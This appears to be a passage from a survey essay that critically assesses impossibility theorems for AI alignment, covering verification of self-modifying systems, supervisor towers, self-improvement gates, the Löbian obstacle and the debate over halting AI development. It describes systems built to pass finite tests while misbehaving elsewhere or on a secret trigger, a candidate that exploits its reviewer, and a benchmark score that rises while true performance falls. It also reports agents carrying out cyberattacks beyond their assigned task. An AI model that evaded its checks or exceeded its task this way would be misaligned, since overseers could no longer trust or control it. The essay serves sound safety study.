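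Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that if AI agents' objectives are unrelated, the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. For example, if each of five agents independently has a 10 percent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41 percent, and it rises with every agent added. Diversity therefore makes people safer only if the harmless agents can stop a harmful one, which the calculation doesn't address. The agents also may not be independent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that similarities between current models may come from shared biases in their training data.

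The proposal also fits poorly with the impossibility claim, because designers who can give agents different objectives, and keep those objectives different, already have a good deal of control over the agents.

### Ten debates between chatbots

To test the idea, the researchers had two groups of language models, one proprietary and one open, separately debate ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth's resources. In each group, "red agents" tried to change the other models' positions. A human expert did this in the proprietary group. In the open group, Mistral-OpenOrca made aggressive or contrarian arguments, and TinyLlama proposed extreme measures, such as government by AI to protect the environment.

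The participants took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row, or 45 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments. For each comment, they calculated an opinion stability index, giving a weight of 40 percent to changes in meaning, 30 percent to changes in emotional tone and 30 percent to changes in complexity, which they estimated with a method based on Kolmogorov complexity. A sharp enough drop in the index counted as a change of opinion. These are the main results:

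| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Red agents | One human | Two models |
| Clusters of similar comments, at the peak | 5 | More than 12 |
| Opinion changes attributed to red agents, for an affected model on one topic | 1–2 | Up to 3–5 |
| Explicit agreements minus disagreements | 123 | 90 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the greater variety among the open models as resilience, because it prevents harmful convergence. But the open group had twice as many red agents, which they acknowledge probably explains some of its greater variability. It also had more participants, which are likely to produce more clusters of opinion. The supplement lists at least eleven open models and about half as many proprietary ones.

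The method of attributing influence adds to the problem. It averages a score for how soon a comment follows a red agent's comment with a score for how similar the two are in meaning, and it credits the red agent with a change of opinion if the average is above 0.6. In a debate of 50 comments, the next comment scores about 0.8 for timing, so it needs a similarity of just over 0.4. Two comments on the same topic could reach that without any influence. With two red agents, more comments come soon after a red agent's comment, so the method will tend to find more influence.

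The researchers checked the metrics themselves on a sample of the debates. They had ChatGPT classify how risky each comment was, although ChatGPT also took part in the debates. The models listed in the preprint include ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which were several generations old when the journal version appeared.

Even without these weaknesses, the experiment would show only that some groups of chatbots express more varied opinions than others. It didn't test whether variety prevents harm, because no agent tried to do damage while the others tried to stop it. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the red agents, which a safety engineer might reasonably call a vulnerability. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that the open models' variability needs governance to limit the risks.

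The debate results do not depend on the theorem. Every debate had a fixed limit, so running it was enough to find out how it ended, and the numbers would have been the same if the halting problem were decidable. No result could have counted against the theorem either, because it concerns all possible agents over unlimited time. The case for diverse AI systems has to rest on evidence that they restrain one another, and that evidence would be just as relevant if alignment were possible.

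### Whether the results hold of people

Panigrahy and Sharan's construction applies to institutions as well as AIs. Suppose a safety office keeps a public register of machines that it certifies will switch themselves off by the end of the year. An inventor builds a machine that checks the register for its own certificate on the last day. If it finds one, it keeps running, and otherwise it switches off. An office that never issues a false certificate cannot certify this machine, but everyone who trusts the office knows that the machine will switch off.

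The same holds of an expert who never makes a mistake and whose verdict the machine can look up. If others trust this expert in the same way, the expert also lacks human-level reasoning by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. The theorem therefore distinguishes the judge whose verdict the machine consults from bystanders who can reason about that judge, and either role can be filled by a human or an AI system. A second AI that trusted the first could also solve the instance. Real experts and current language models make mistakes, so the theorem does not apply to them.

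Vassilev's theorem also applies to people who rely on machine-checkable proofs. A censor cannot prove that the shortest description of a forbidden letter exceeds a certain length, but can still discard the letter. Vassilev accepts the comparison, writing that AI systems are limited "in ways similar to humans".

The convergence proof applies to any office whose clerks follow written rules, because people with enough paper and time can carry out any program. A rulebook might tell the clerks to alternate between granting and refusing licences until they find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody knows whether their decisions would ever settle, and no algorithm can answer that question for every rulebook. The government can still end the alternation by repealing the rule. The argument from Gödel also applies to people if human reasoning is mechanical, and none of the three papers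 tries to show that it is not.

None of these results gives a reason to think AI is harder to control than people are. Audits, appeals and dismissals keep fallible experts and institutions in check as long as overseers can understand what is happening and intervene in time. Advanced AI might act too fast for that or resist being overruled, but those dangers do not depend on any theorem in the three papers.

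## Self-modifying systems and chains of AI supervisors, 2026

If an AI can rewrite its own code, a proof that its current version is safe does not cover later versions. In Part II of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which has no known peer review, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can solve this problem, and that having AI systems supervise one another does not solve it either.

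### Rewriting as a function from programs to programs

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an update rule, a computable function that takes any program's text and returns the text of its next version. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of versions. He calls the sequence static once all later versions compute the same thing, even if their code keeps changing.

Suppose a drug pump runs a schedule, a program that takes a number n and outputs the dose due in n days. Every night, the update rule moves the schedule forward by a day. A schedule counts as safe if today's dose (n = 0) is at most 10 units. A schedule of 5 units today and 50 tomorrow is safe, but its next version is not.

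The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update preserves its safety status, meaning that the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem requires three things, all of which hold for the pump:

- If two programs compute the same thing, so do their next versions.
- A program that loops forever on every input is unsafe, and so is its next version.
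- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the update:

1. Whether the update preserves a program's status depends only on what the program computes, so it is a semantic property.
2. The looping program has this property, because it and its next version are both unsafe.
3. A safe program with an unsafe next version lacks the property.
4. Some programs therefore have the property and others lack it, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

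### Systems already known to be safe

The theorem is correct, but developers would normally ask about the next version of a system they have already shown to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita claims in a corollary that no algorithm can answer this question either. The claim does not follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample to it.

In the example, a program counts as safe if it stops on every input. The update keeps the program's behaviour on input 0 and makes it loop on every other input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether the next version of any safe program is safe.

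The theorem still holds in this example, but only because it also covers unsafe programs. Since the next version is always unsafe, the update preserves a program's status exactly when the program is already unsafe. Checking this requires deciding whether the current program is total, which is undecidable. The corollary assumes that the answer is already known.

The corollary does hold for some update rules, including the pump's. For any Turing machine T, one can write a schedule that gives 5 units today. To find tomorrow's dose, it runs T and outputs 5 only if T stops. This schedule is certainly safe today, but its next version is safe exactly when T stops, and no algorithm can decide whether T stops for every T.

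Even this corrected corollary concerns all possible schedules, but a schedule that alternates between 4 and 5 units forever is easy to judge. Each update swaps the 4s and 5s, but no dose ever exceeds 10 units, so every version is safe.

### The claimed choice between generality and safety

The alternating schedule also contradicts the corollary's other claim, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita defines a general AI as one that keeps modifying itself without restriction, so he infers that only narrow AI can be certified this way.

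How much a system changes is a poor measure of how general it is. The pump's schedule changes every night but has no intelligence. A universal Turing machine can run any program without being modified. A system can also learn without altering its program, by storing what it learns as data. A proof about the program that holds for any stored data remains valid as the system learns.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that it may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. He thinks a system restricted in this way loses some capacity for self-improvement, but the loss can be small. For example, if updates can change a neural network but not the filter that checks its outputs, the filter's guarantee covers every version of the network.

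He also notes that even when every check is decidable, a new version may start acting before the verifier has finished checking it. Pausing the system until the check is complete removes this risk but causes delay.

In Part III he considers verifiers that rely on tests. Suppose version t of a system is tested on inputs 0 to t. He constructs a sequence in which version t behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, so every version passes its tests but is unsafe. A similar system exists for any verifier that checks only the outputs for a finite list of inputs and approves whenever those outputs are acceptable.

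The construction works only if the list is known in advance. A tester who chose inputs at random from a large range would expose this system almost immediately, but not one that misbehaved only when given a secret password. Gumbau Mezquita claims that any verifier that always finishes can check only part of a system's behaviour. But a verifier can also read the code, and a proof by induction can cover infinitely many inputs.

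### Towers of supervisors

If no simple program can check a general AI, perhaps a second AI could supervise it, a third could supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no finite tower of this kind gives an unconditional certificate that the AI at the bottom will stay safe:

1. A supervisor that can judge everything a general AI might do must itself be Turing-complete. He assumes that it also modifies itself.
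2. By the theorem about updates, no algorithm can decide whether such a supervisor will still work correctly after its next update.
3. Adding another supervisor above it adds another system with the same problem.
4. The supervisor at the top has nothing above it, so every certificate the tower issues depends on a system that nobody has certified.

He presents this as a formal counterpart to Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers and applies it to scalable oversight, research on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person works with copies of an AI, and their joint answers train a stronger one. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems that people have already trained help them evaluate the next one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that in all three, an overseer weaker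 than the system will miss some violations, while one strong enough to see them is too complex to certify.

The argument draws a conclusion about particular supervisors from a result about the class of all possible ones. A real tower contains specific programs, and the theorem about updates does not show that any of them lacks a proof of correctness. Supervisors also don't have to modify themselves. Even if judging a general AI requires a Turing-complete program, that program can stay fixed, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

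A supervisor also doesn't have to be as expressive as the system it supervises. Making it Turing-complete would not let it judge every system perfectly, since Rice's theorem shows that no program can. A small proof checker, used as a conservative verifier, can check proofs about Turing-complete systems. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists proof-carrying code among the ways to contain an AI and describes its verifier as "fast and tractable".

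A tower can therefore end in a small checker that people can inspect, if there is a formal statement to prove. Debate and the other proposals are meant mainly for questions that have no such statement, such as whether a research plan is wise. An AI overseer may judge these questions badly, and overseers with similar training may make the same mistakes. Both are serious objections to relying on such a tower, but neither depends on the theorem. The theorem rules out an unconditional certificate for these methods, but they do not need one to improve human judgement.

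### A change that is good only if rejected

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a simpler arrangement, in which an AI proposes changes to itself and an automated gate accepts or rejects them. The gate could be a set of tests or another AI model. They ask whether a gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. To keep the proof simple, they give a program a score of 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

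1. Let p be a current program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. A theorem of Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.
3. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
4. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate has missed an improvement.

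Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem. They value the construction because it resembles an AI that learns to predict its reviewer and exploits the prediction. However, a conservative gate would reject q and miss only an improvement.

They also show that adding randomness does not help. If a gate tosses coins and is wrong with probability at most one third, a deterministic program can try all the possible tosses and choose the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret does not make it perfect either, and the same is true of a virus detector.

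### Why searching is no easier

To improve itself, a system only has to find one clear improvement in a list of proposals, and it can skip any that are difficult to judge. Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher can always do this correctly, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals.

Their generator proposes a candidate q first, then only copies of the current program p, which scores 0. The candidate runs the searcher on this same generator. If the searcher picks q, q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise q outputs 1 and is an improvement, but the searcher has either picked a copy of p or wrongly reported that there is no improvement. Only q could improve on p, so to find an improvement the searcher must correctly decide whether q is one.

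Their third theorem gives conditions under which a search works. Designers limit how many steps each candidate may run, how many proposals the searcher considers, and how long the generator may take to produce each one. A candidate now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within its step limit. The searcher runs the candidates one by one and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. The search always stops. Judged by this limited score, any program it returns is an improvement, and it finds an improvement whenever there is one among the proposals it can generate in time.

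The self-referring candidate no longer causes trouble. It would have to run the whole search, which takes longer than its step limit allows, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, provided the searcher can calculate them in advance. Moser and colleagues have formalised all three theorems in Lean.

### A rising score and falling performance

The guarantee covers only the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score, which has no time limit, falls. With six tasks, their construction gives these results:

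| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and makes another slow correct answer wrong. The gate counts only answers given within the time limit, so it accepts every update. No program in the series refers to itself, and nobody is trying to deceive the gate.

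This result is more relevant to current practice than the impossibility theorems, because developers do test AI systems with fixed benchmarks and time limits. It shows that such a decline can happen but doesn't establish how often. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline if the limit were long enough to include the slow answers.

### Changes that carry a proof

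A gate can also require a proof for each change. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that checking a finite proof is decidable, so such a gate always either accepts or rejects a change. The best-known such design is the Gödel machine, which *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code. When it finds both, the machine switches. Keeping the present code could allow a better change later, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile.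 Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best available, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. This protects people only if the utility function penalizes harm to them heavily enough. Designers who care mainly about safety could instead require a proof that the next version will not do a specified harm while it runs and will require the same proof before any further change. If the first version meets both conditions, so does every later one, by induction. The system can keep changing without limit, and nobody has to predict which changes it will propose.

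Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that requires a proof of improvement misses infinitely many improvements, as measured by their simple score. The gate needs a proof that the current program scores 0, but there may be no such proof if that program runs forever.

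Suppose the current program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the candidate outputs 1 immediately. If the conjecture is true, the candidate is an improvement, but nobody can yet prove that it is. Switching would still be harmless, because the candidate has the highest possible score. A gate that required only a proof that the candidate is at least as good could accept it. Under this score, such a gate could accept every real improvement, because an improved program outputs 1 after finitely many steps, and that run proves its score. For richer measures, such as giving the right answer on infinitely many inputs, proof-based gates would miss some improvements.

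This does not trouble Schmidhuber, who writes that without a proof of a change's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes because tests support them, and practical self-improving systems do too. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems use benchmarks in place of proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues require statistical evidence for each change and limit the risk of error over the whole series. These methods can accept useful changes that nobody can prove useful, but their evidence concerns a chosen evaluation, so the true score can still fall, as it does in the table.

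### Trusting a successor

The designers make the induction argument from outside the system, assuming that its axioms are true. A system that has to approve its own successors faces a further difficulty if those successors will act on their own proofs. A Gödel machine faces this difficulty even when the change is a small one to its proof searcher. To approve the new version, it has to establish that the changes the new version proves to be good really are good.

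A self-modifying system cannot check its successor's proofs before they exist, so it would have to prove in advance that all their conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem prevents this when both versions use the same theory, because a theory can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can already prove A.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Their *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concerns agents that approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same. The obstacle arises even when the successor is easy to understand. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a logical model in which an agent cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

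An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T1 be a theory T0 plus the assumption that everything T0 proves is true, and build T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way. An agent that reasons in T3 can trust a successor that uses T2, which can trust one that uses T1, which can trust one that uses T0. The chain then ends, and each agent in it can prove less than the one before.

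Careless ways of letting an agent place more trust in its successors lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it does not matter when. The agent concludes that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the task to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

Designers can avoid the obstacle by keeping part of the system fixed. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" while the rest of the AI becomes very powerful. A proof checker is a suitable fixed part because it is small and rarely needs improvement. The system can replace the program that searches for proofs, since the checker will reject any faulty proof the new program produces. But the system cannot switch to a stronger theory by itself, so people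 would have to decide whether to trust new axioms.

Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties over time, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Small doubts can still add up over many generations, as small yearly risks do in Yampolskiy's argument.

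## Whether impossibility results justify halting AI development

Proofs, filters and cautious gates can reduce the risks of advanced AI, but none of them removes every doubt about a real system. Some people conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Their argument has three premises:

1. No method can guarantee that a superintelligence will never cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe could be human extinction, so nobody should build a superintelligence without such a guarantee.
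3. If companies keep developing more capable AI, they will eventually build a superintelligence.
4. Therefore, they should stop.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 is a forecast, so computability theory has no bearing on it. Someone who thinks companies can keep improving AI without ever reaching superintelligence could accept the other two premises and call only for a limit on capability.

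### Who makes the argument

Yampolskiy argues for halting AI development in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview about his 2024 book. The "perpetual safety machine" he says is needed would be the most complex software ever written, and would have to work on the first try and run without bugs for a hundred years or more. He concludes, "The only way to win this game is not to play it."

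Ellen presents two versions of Landry's argument that self-maintaining machines would eventually kill everyone. In the weaker version, nobody can establish that the probability of extinction stays below any reasonable limit. Ellen considers this enough reason never to come close to building general AI under the precautionary principle, which roughly means avoiding a grave danger even when the evidence for it is incomplete. In the stronger version, extinction is certain in the long run. Both are claims about probability, so either would support a halt more directly than an undecidability theorem does. But no computability result establishes either claim, and Landry's evolutionary argument lacks the estimates it would need to do so.

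In the forum essay *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, Jeffs (2023) imagines that Manhattan Project physicists had calculated that the first atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Governments could then have guarded uranium supplies, monitored enrichment plants and punished anyone who tried to build a bomb. Jeffs proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible, and expects a clear proof to greatly strengthen the case for governments to regulate AI. After a commenter pointed out that such prizes normally reward a proof either way, Jeffs agreed that a disproof should win too.

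The physicists were asking about a particular device. They could compare the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy the fireball would lose as radiation, and the answer could have gone either way. A diagonal construction gives no comparable information about a particular AI. To serve Jeffs's purpose, a proof would have to show that every AI above some level of ability is dangerous, or at least that nobody can tell which ones are safe.

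### What kind of guarantee is impossible

Premise 1 is true if a guarantee means complete certainty about a physical system, but in that sense bridges cannot be guaranteed either. Undecidability does not rule out a guarantee in the sense of a proof that a particular program has a specified property.

One commenter on the essay, Yair Halberstadt, doubted that alignment could be impossible, since people could in principle simulate the wisest and most moral humans at 10,000 times normal speed. Jeffs replied that these minds might fail at 20,000 or 30,000 times, when greater power brought new temptations. The proof Jeffs wants would therefore rule out a guarantee that holds "all the way up", at every level of intelligence. But developers could stop at a level where they had good reason to trust the system. A proof that every guarantee fails at some higher level would support a limit on intelligence,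 but it would be of little use unless it also showed where to set that limit.

Another commenter, Dweomite, pointed out that people need only one aligned AI, so an impossibility result would have to go further than the halting theorem and show that nobody can prove any AI aligned. Even then, a developer who was 99.9 percent sure an AI was aligned might launch it. Dweomite added that if the world agreed never to launch an AI without a mathematical proof of alignment, advocates of a halt would already have mostly won, whether or not such a proof was possible.

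The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. A government that insists on a proof can refuse permission today because no developer has one. If it accepts 99.9 percent confidence instead, learning that 100 percent is impossible gives it no reason to change its policy.

### Whether extinction is a special case

If premise 2 applied to every technology that might conceivably cause extinction, people would have to give up their phones. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that phones also lack a safety proof, and nobody can prove that a new vaccine or strain of wheat will never contribute to a disaster.

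Defenders answer that extinction is a different kind of loss. In the interview, Yampolskiy contrasts it with having an account hacked, after which the owner gets a new password and credit card. Engineers usually make technologies safe by learning from accidents, but extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence that a superintelligence is safe than that an app is, but not to demand certainty, because some risk of extinction remains whatever people do.

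Halting AI development could also risk extinction, because an advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise kill everyone. A defender of halting therefore can't settle the question by treating extinction as infinitely bad, so that no benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it, since both options carry that chance. The choice depends on which option makes extinction more likely, and undecidability results don't establish that.

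A ban cannot meet premise 2's standard either. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone secretly breaks the ban and builds a superintelligence, the chance of it happening within a century is about 63 percent. Jeffs recognises that guarding uranium would not have made the world safe, and claims only that one can see a path to survival. This is a sensible defence of a ban, but a developer could defend a safety method the same way.

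### An expected-loss example

Suppose that a superintelligence would save 40 million lives if all went well, and would otherwise kill all 8 billion people. These figures are invented. The table compares the expected deaths with the expected number of lives saved, for several probabilities of disaster:

| Probability of disaster | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
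| 10 percent | 800 million | 36 million | Do not build |
| 1 percent | 80 million | 39.6 million | Do not build |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | about 40 million | Build |
| One in a million | 8,000 | about 40 million | Build |

Which choice is better changes at a probability of about 0.5 percent. The theorem that no universal verifier exists is compatible with every row, so it cannot show which choice is better.

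If someone considers extinction a hundred times as bad as 8 billion deaths, perhaps because it also prevents all future generations, the threshold in the example falls to about one in 20,000. If extinction counts only as 8 billion deaths, but the superintelligence would save 400 million lives instead of 40 million, the threshold rises to about 4.8 percent. Both judgements change the threshold greatly, but neither makes it zero.

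Many people in the field think the risk is well above these thresholds. The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, reports that engineers who build the leading systems usually put the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 to 20 percent, and that Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99 percent. With the table's original figures, even a 1 percent chance is a reason not to build. So there can be a strong argument for stopping, but it rests on these risk estimates.

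Yampolskiy supports his own estimate partly with evidence from current systems, saying that people have managed to make every large language model do something its developers did not intend. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from an unintended action to the deaths of billions. Yampolskiy replied that the damage a system can do grows with its capabilities. This is a serious argument, but it does not show how often a more capable system's failures would be fatal.

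### A permanent ban or a pause

If AI development should continue only with a guarantee of safety, and no such guarantee is possible, then the impossibility results support a permanent ban. A temporary pause would make no sense, because the condition for ending it could never be met. People who propose a pause must believe that waiting will help, for example because researchers will make AI safer or governments will learn to supervise it.

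Suppose that the 40 million lives in the example would be saved over ten years, 4 million a year, so that a two-year delay would result in 8 million deaths. The delay is worthwhile if researchers use it to reduce the probability of disaster by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Reducing it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, for instance, would prevent 40 million expected deaths. If nothing researchers did could reduce the risk, the delay would result in those 8 million deaths without preventing any.

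The most prominent recent call for a ban falls between the two. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work.

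Signatories interpret this differently. One of them wrote in Asia Times that it is an unequivocal call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both readings fit the text because the prohibition's length depends on whether anyone can meet its conditions. If safe superintelligence is impossible and scientists recognise this, the prohibition would never end. Signatories can support the same policy now without agreeing on whether safe superintelligence is possible.

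### Stopping because nobody knows how to succeed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the development of superintelligence, but they do not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. In a 2025 book they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people were not on course to solve alignment in time, but that he was not making the much stronger claim that it is unsolvable.

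Soares, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares AI to a bridge. He writes that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. They would not first ask for a proof that safe bridges are impossible, and they could reopen the bridge after repairs.

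The comparison with a bridge is persuasive about the burden of evidence, since even the lower range would be intolerable for a bridge. It is less helpful for judging the harm a halt could do or how to enforce one. Drivers can usually take another route, whereas stopping AI might delay cures for diseases. A bridge also has one owner who can close it, but many companies and countries are developing AI. These differences might change what governments should do, but they don't reduce the risk.

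Karl von Wendt, another commenter on Jeffs's essay, also thinks that an impossibility proof would change little. He thinks people should not build an AI they do not know how to control, whether or not a method for controlling it exists. He expects a company facing such a proof to reply that the proof's assumptions do not apply to its system. The 2021 containment proof is vulnerable to this reply, because a company can say that it isn't building a universal verifier. A commenter called dr_s thinks that a rigorous proof would still help against people who dismiss the danger as science fiction. Von Wendt agrees, but points out that critics could call the proof's assumptions science fiction too.

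### The risk of discouraging safety research

An impossibility proof could also have the opposite effect from what Jeffs hopes. The Cambridge researchers who responded to the containment proof in 2021 worried that such claims would draw resources away from safety research. If companies kept building more capable systems anyway, the danger would remain and fewer people would be working to reduce it.

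The effect of an impossibility proof depends on who believes it. A government convinced by the proof might stop AI development, while a funder convinced by it might stop paying for safety research that seems hopeless. The funder can act alone and immediately, but a worldwide halt needs many governments to agree. A misleading proof could therefore do harm by reducing safety research without stopping development, even if everyone who publicised it wanted to make people safer.

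Von Wendt argues that alignment research would be worthwhile even if alignment were impossible, because it teaches people about the dangers. Jeffs did not want to divert dozens of people from promising alignment work, and hoped that a failed attempt at a proof would suggest new approaches or show which ones to abandon. Unlike a vague claim that AI is uncontrollable, a precise theorem can give researchers this kind of direction. For example, the result about universal verifiers is a good reason to work on conservative verifiers and on systems that are easy to verify.

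### The reasons behind the calls of 2025 and 2026

The major public calls to stop or slow AI are not based on computability theory. The Statement on Superintelligence contains no theorem. Hardin's reasons, in the announcement for the Future of Life Institute, are that leading experts expect superintelligence within ten years and warn that nobody knows how to control it. Hardin also cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

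Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the statement, wants researchers to find out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". His aim assumes that such a design may exist. The actor Stephen Fry comes closer to an impossibility argument when he writes that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. But the announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and this definition alone does not imply that people could not control it.

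On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) described its language as "notably careful and slightly vague".

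That wording allowed people with different views to sign. thezvi quotes one OpenAI employee who is "not in favor of stopping" and another, Micah Carroll, who thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A signatory from Google DeepMind raised a concern close to the verification problem, writing that people can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". The word "yet" distinguishes this from an impossibility claim, and the signatory wants the option of a slowdown until such tests exist.

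Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further than the letter in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could speed up progress, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

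Both of Amodei's reasons are claims about what AI systems do or may soon do, so further evidence could strengthen or weaken them. He is not asking for a halt, but he thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. That would be a poor reason to wait if alignment were impossible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He directly disagrees with Yampolskiy, who accepts that people can keep up with the dangers for a while but not indefinitely. Amodei runs a company that profits from AI, so he has a financial interest in the view that people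 can build it safely, which is a reason to check his claims carefully. The theorems do not refute those claims, however.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. They are a stricter standard than a developer's word but do not require a guarantee.

Suppose a company wants an AI to run a water treatment plant. Its safety case might include a proof that a separate controller limits the dose of each chemical, results from a year of trials, and evidence that the staff can take over within a minute. Inspectors would look for gaps, such as a faulty sensor that misleads both the AI and the staff, and would refuse permission if the company could not address them. Like a conservative verifier, the inspectors could reject some safe systems. Undecidability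 does not prevent them from making this decision, because they only have to judge this plant and can accept a small remaining risk.

The quality of the evidence depends on who collects it. Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so the evaluators can check whether a company follows its stated safety practices. This would make it harder for a company to omit unfavourable results from its case.

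Safety cases are much weaker when the possible loss is extinction. No one can measure that risk by running thousands of trials of a superintelligence, so the case has to depend heavily on reasoning about how the system works, which may be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of disaster, but inspectors think there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If they also think a serious mistake would mean a 10 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possible mistake. Anyone who will accept a risk of at most one in 20,000 should refuse permission until the developer has a more reliable argument, even if a safe superintelligence is possible.
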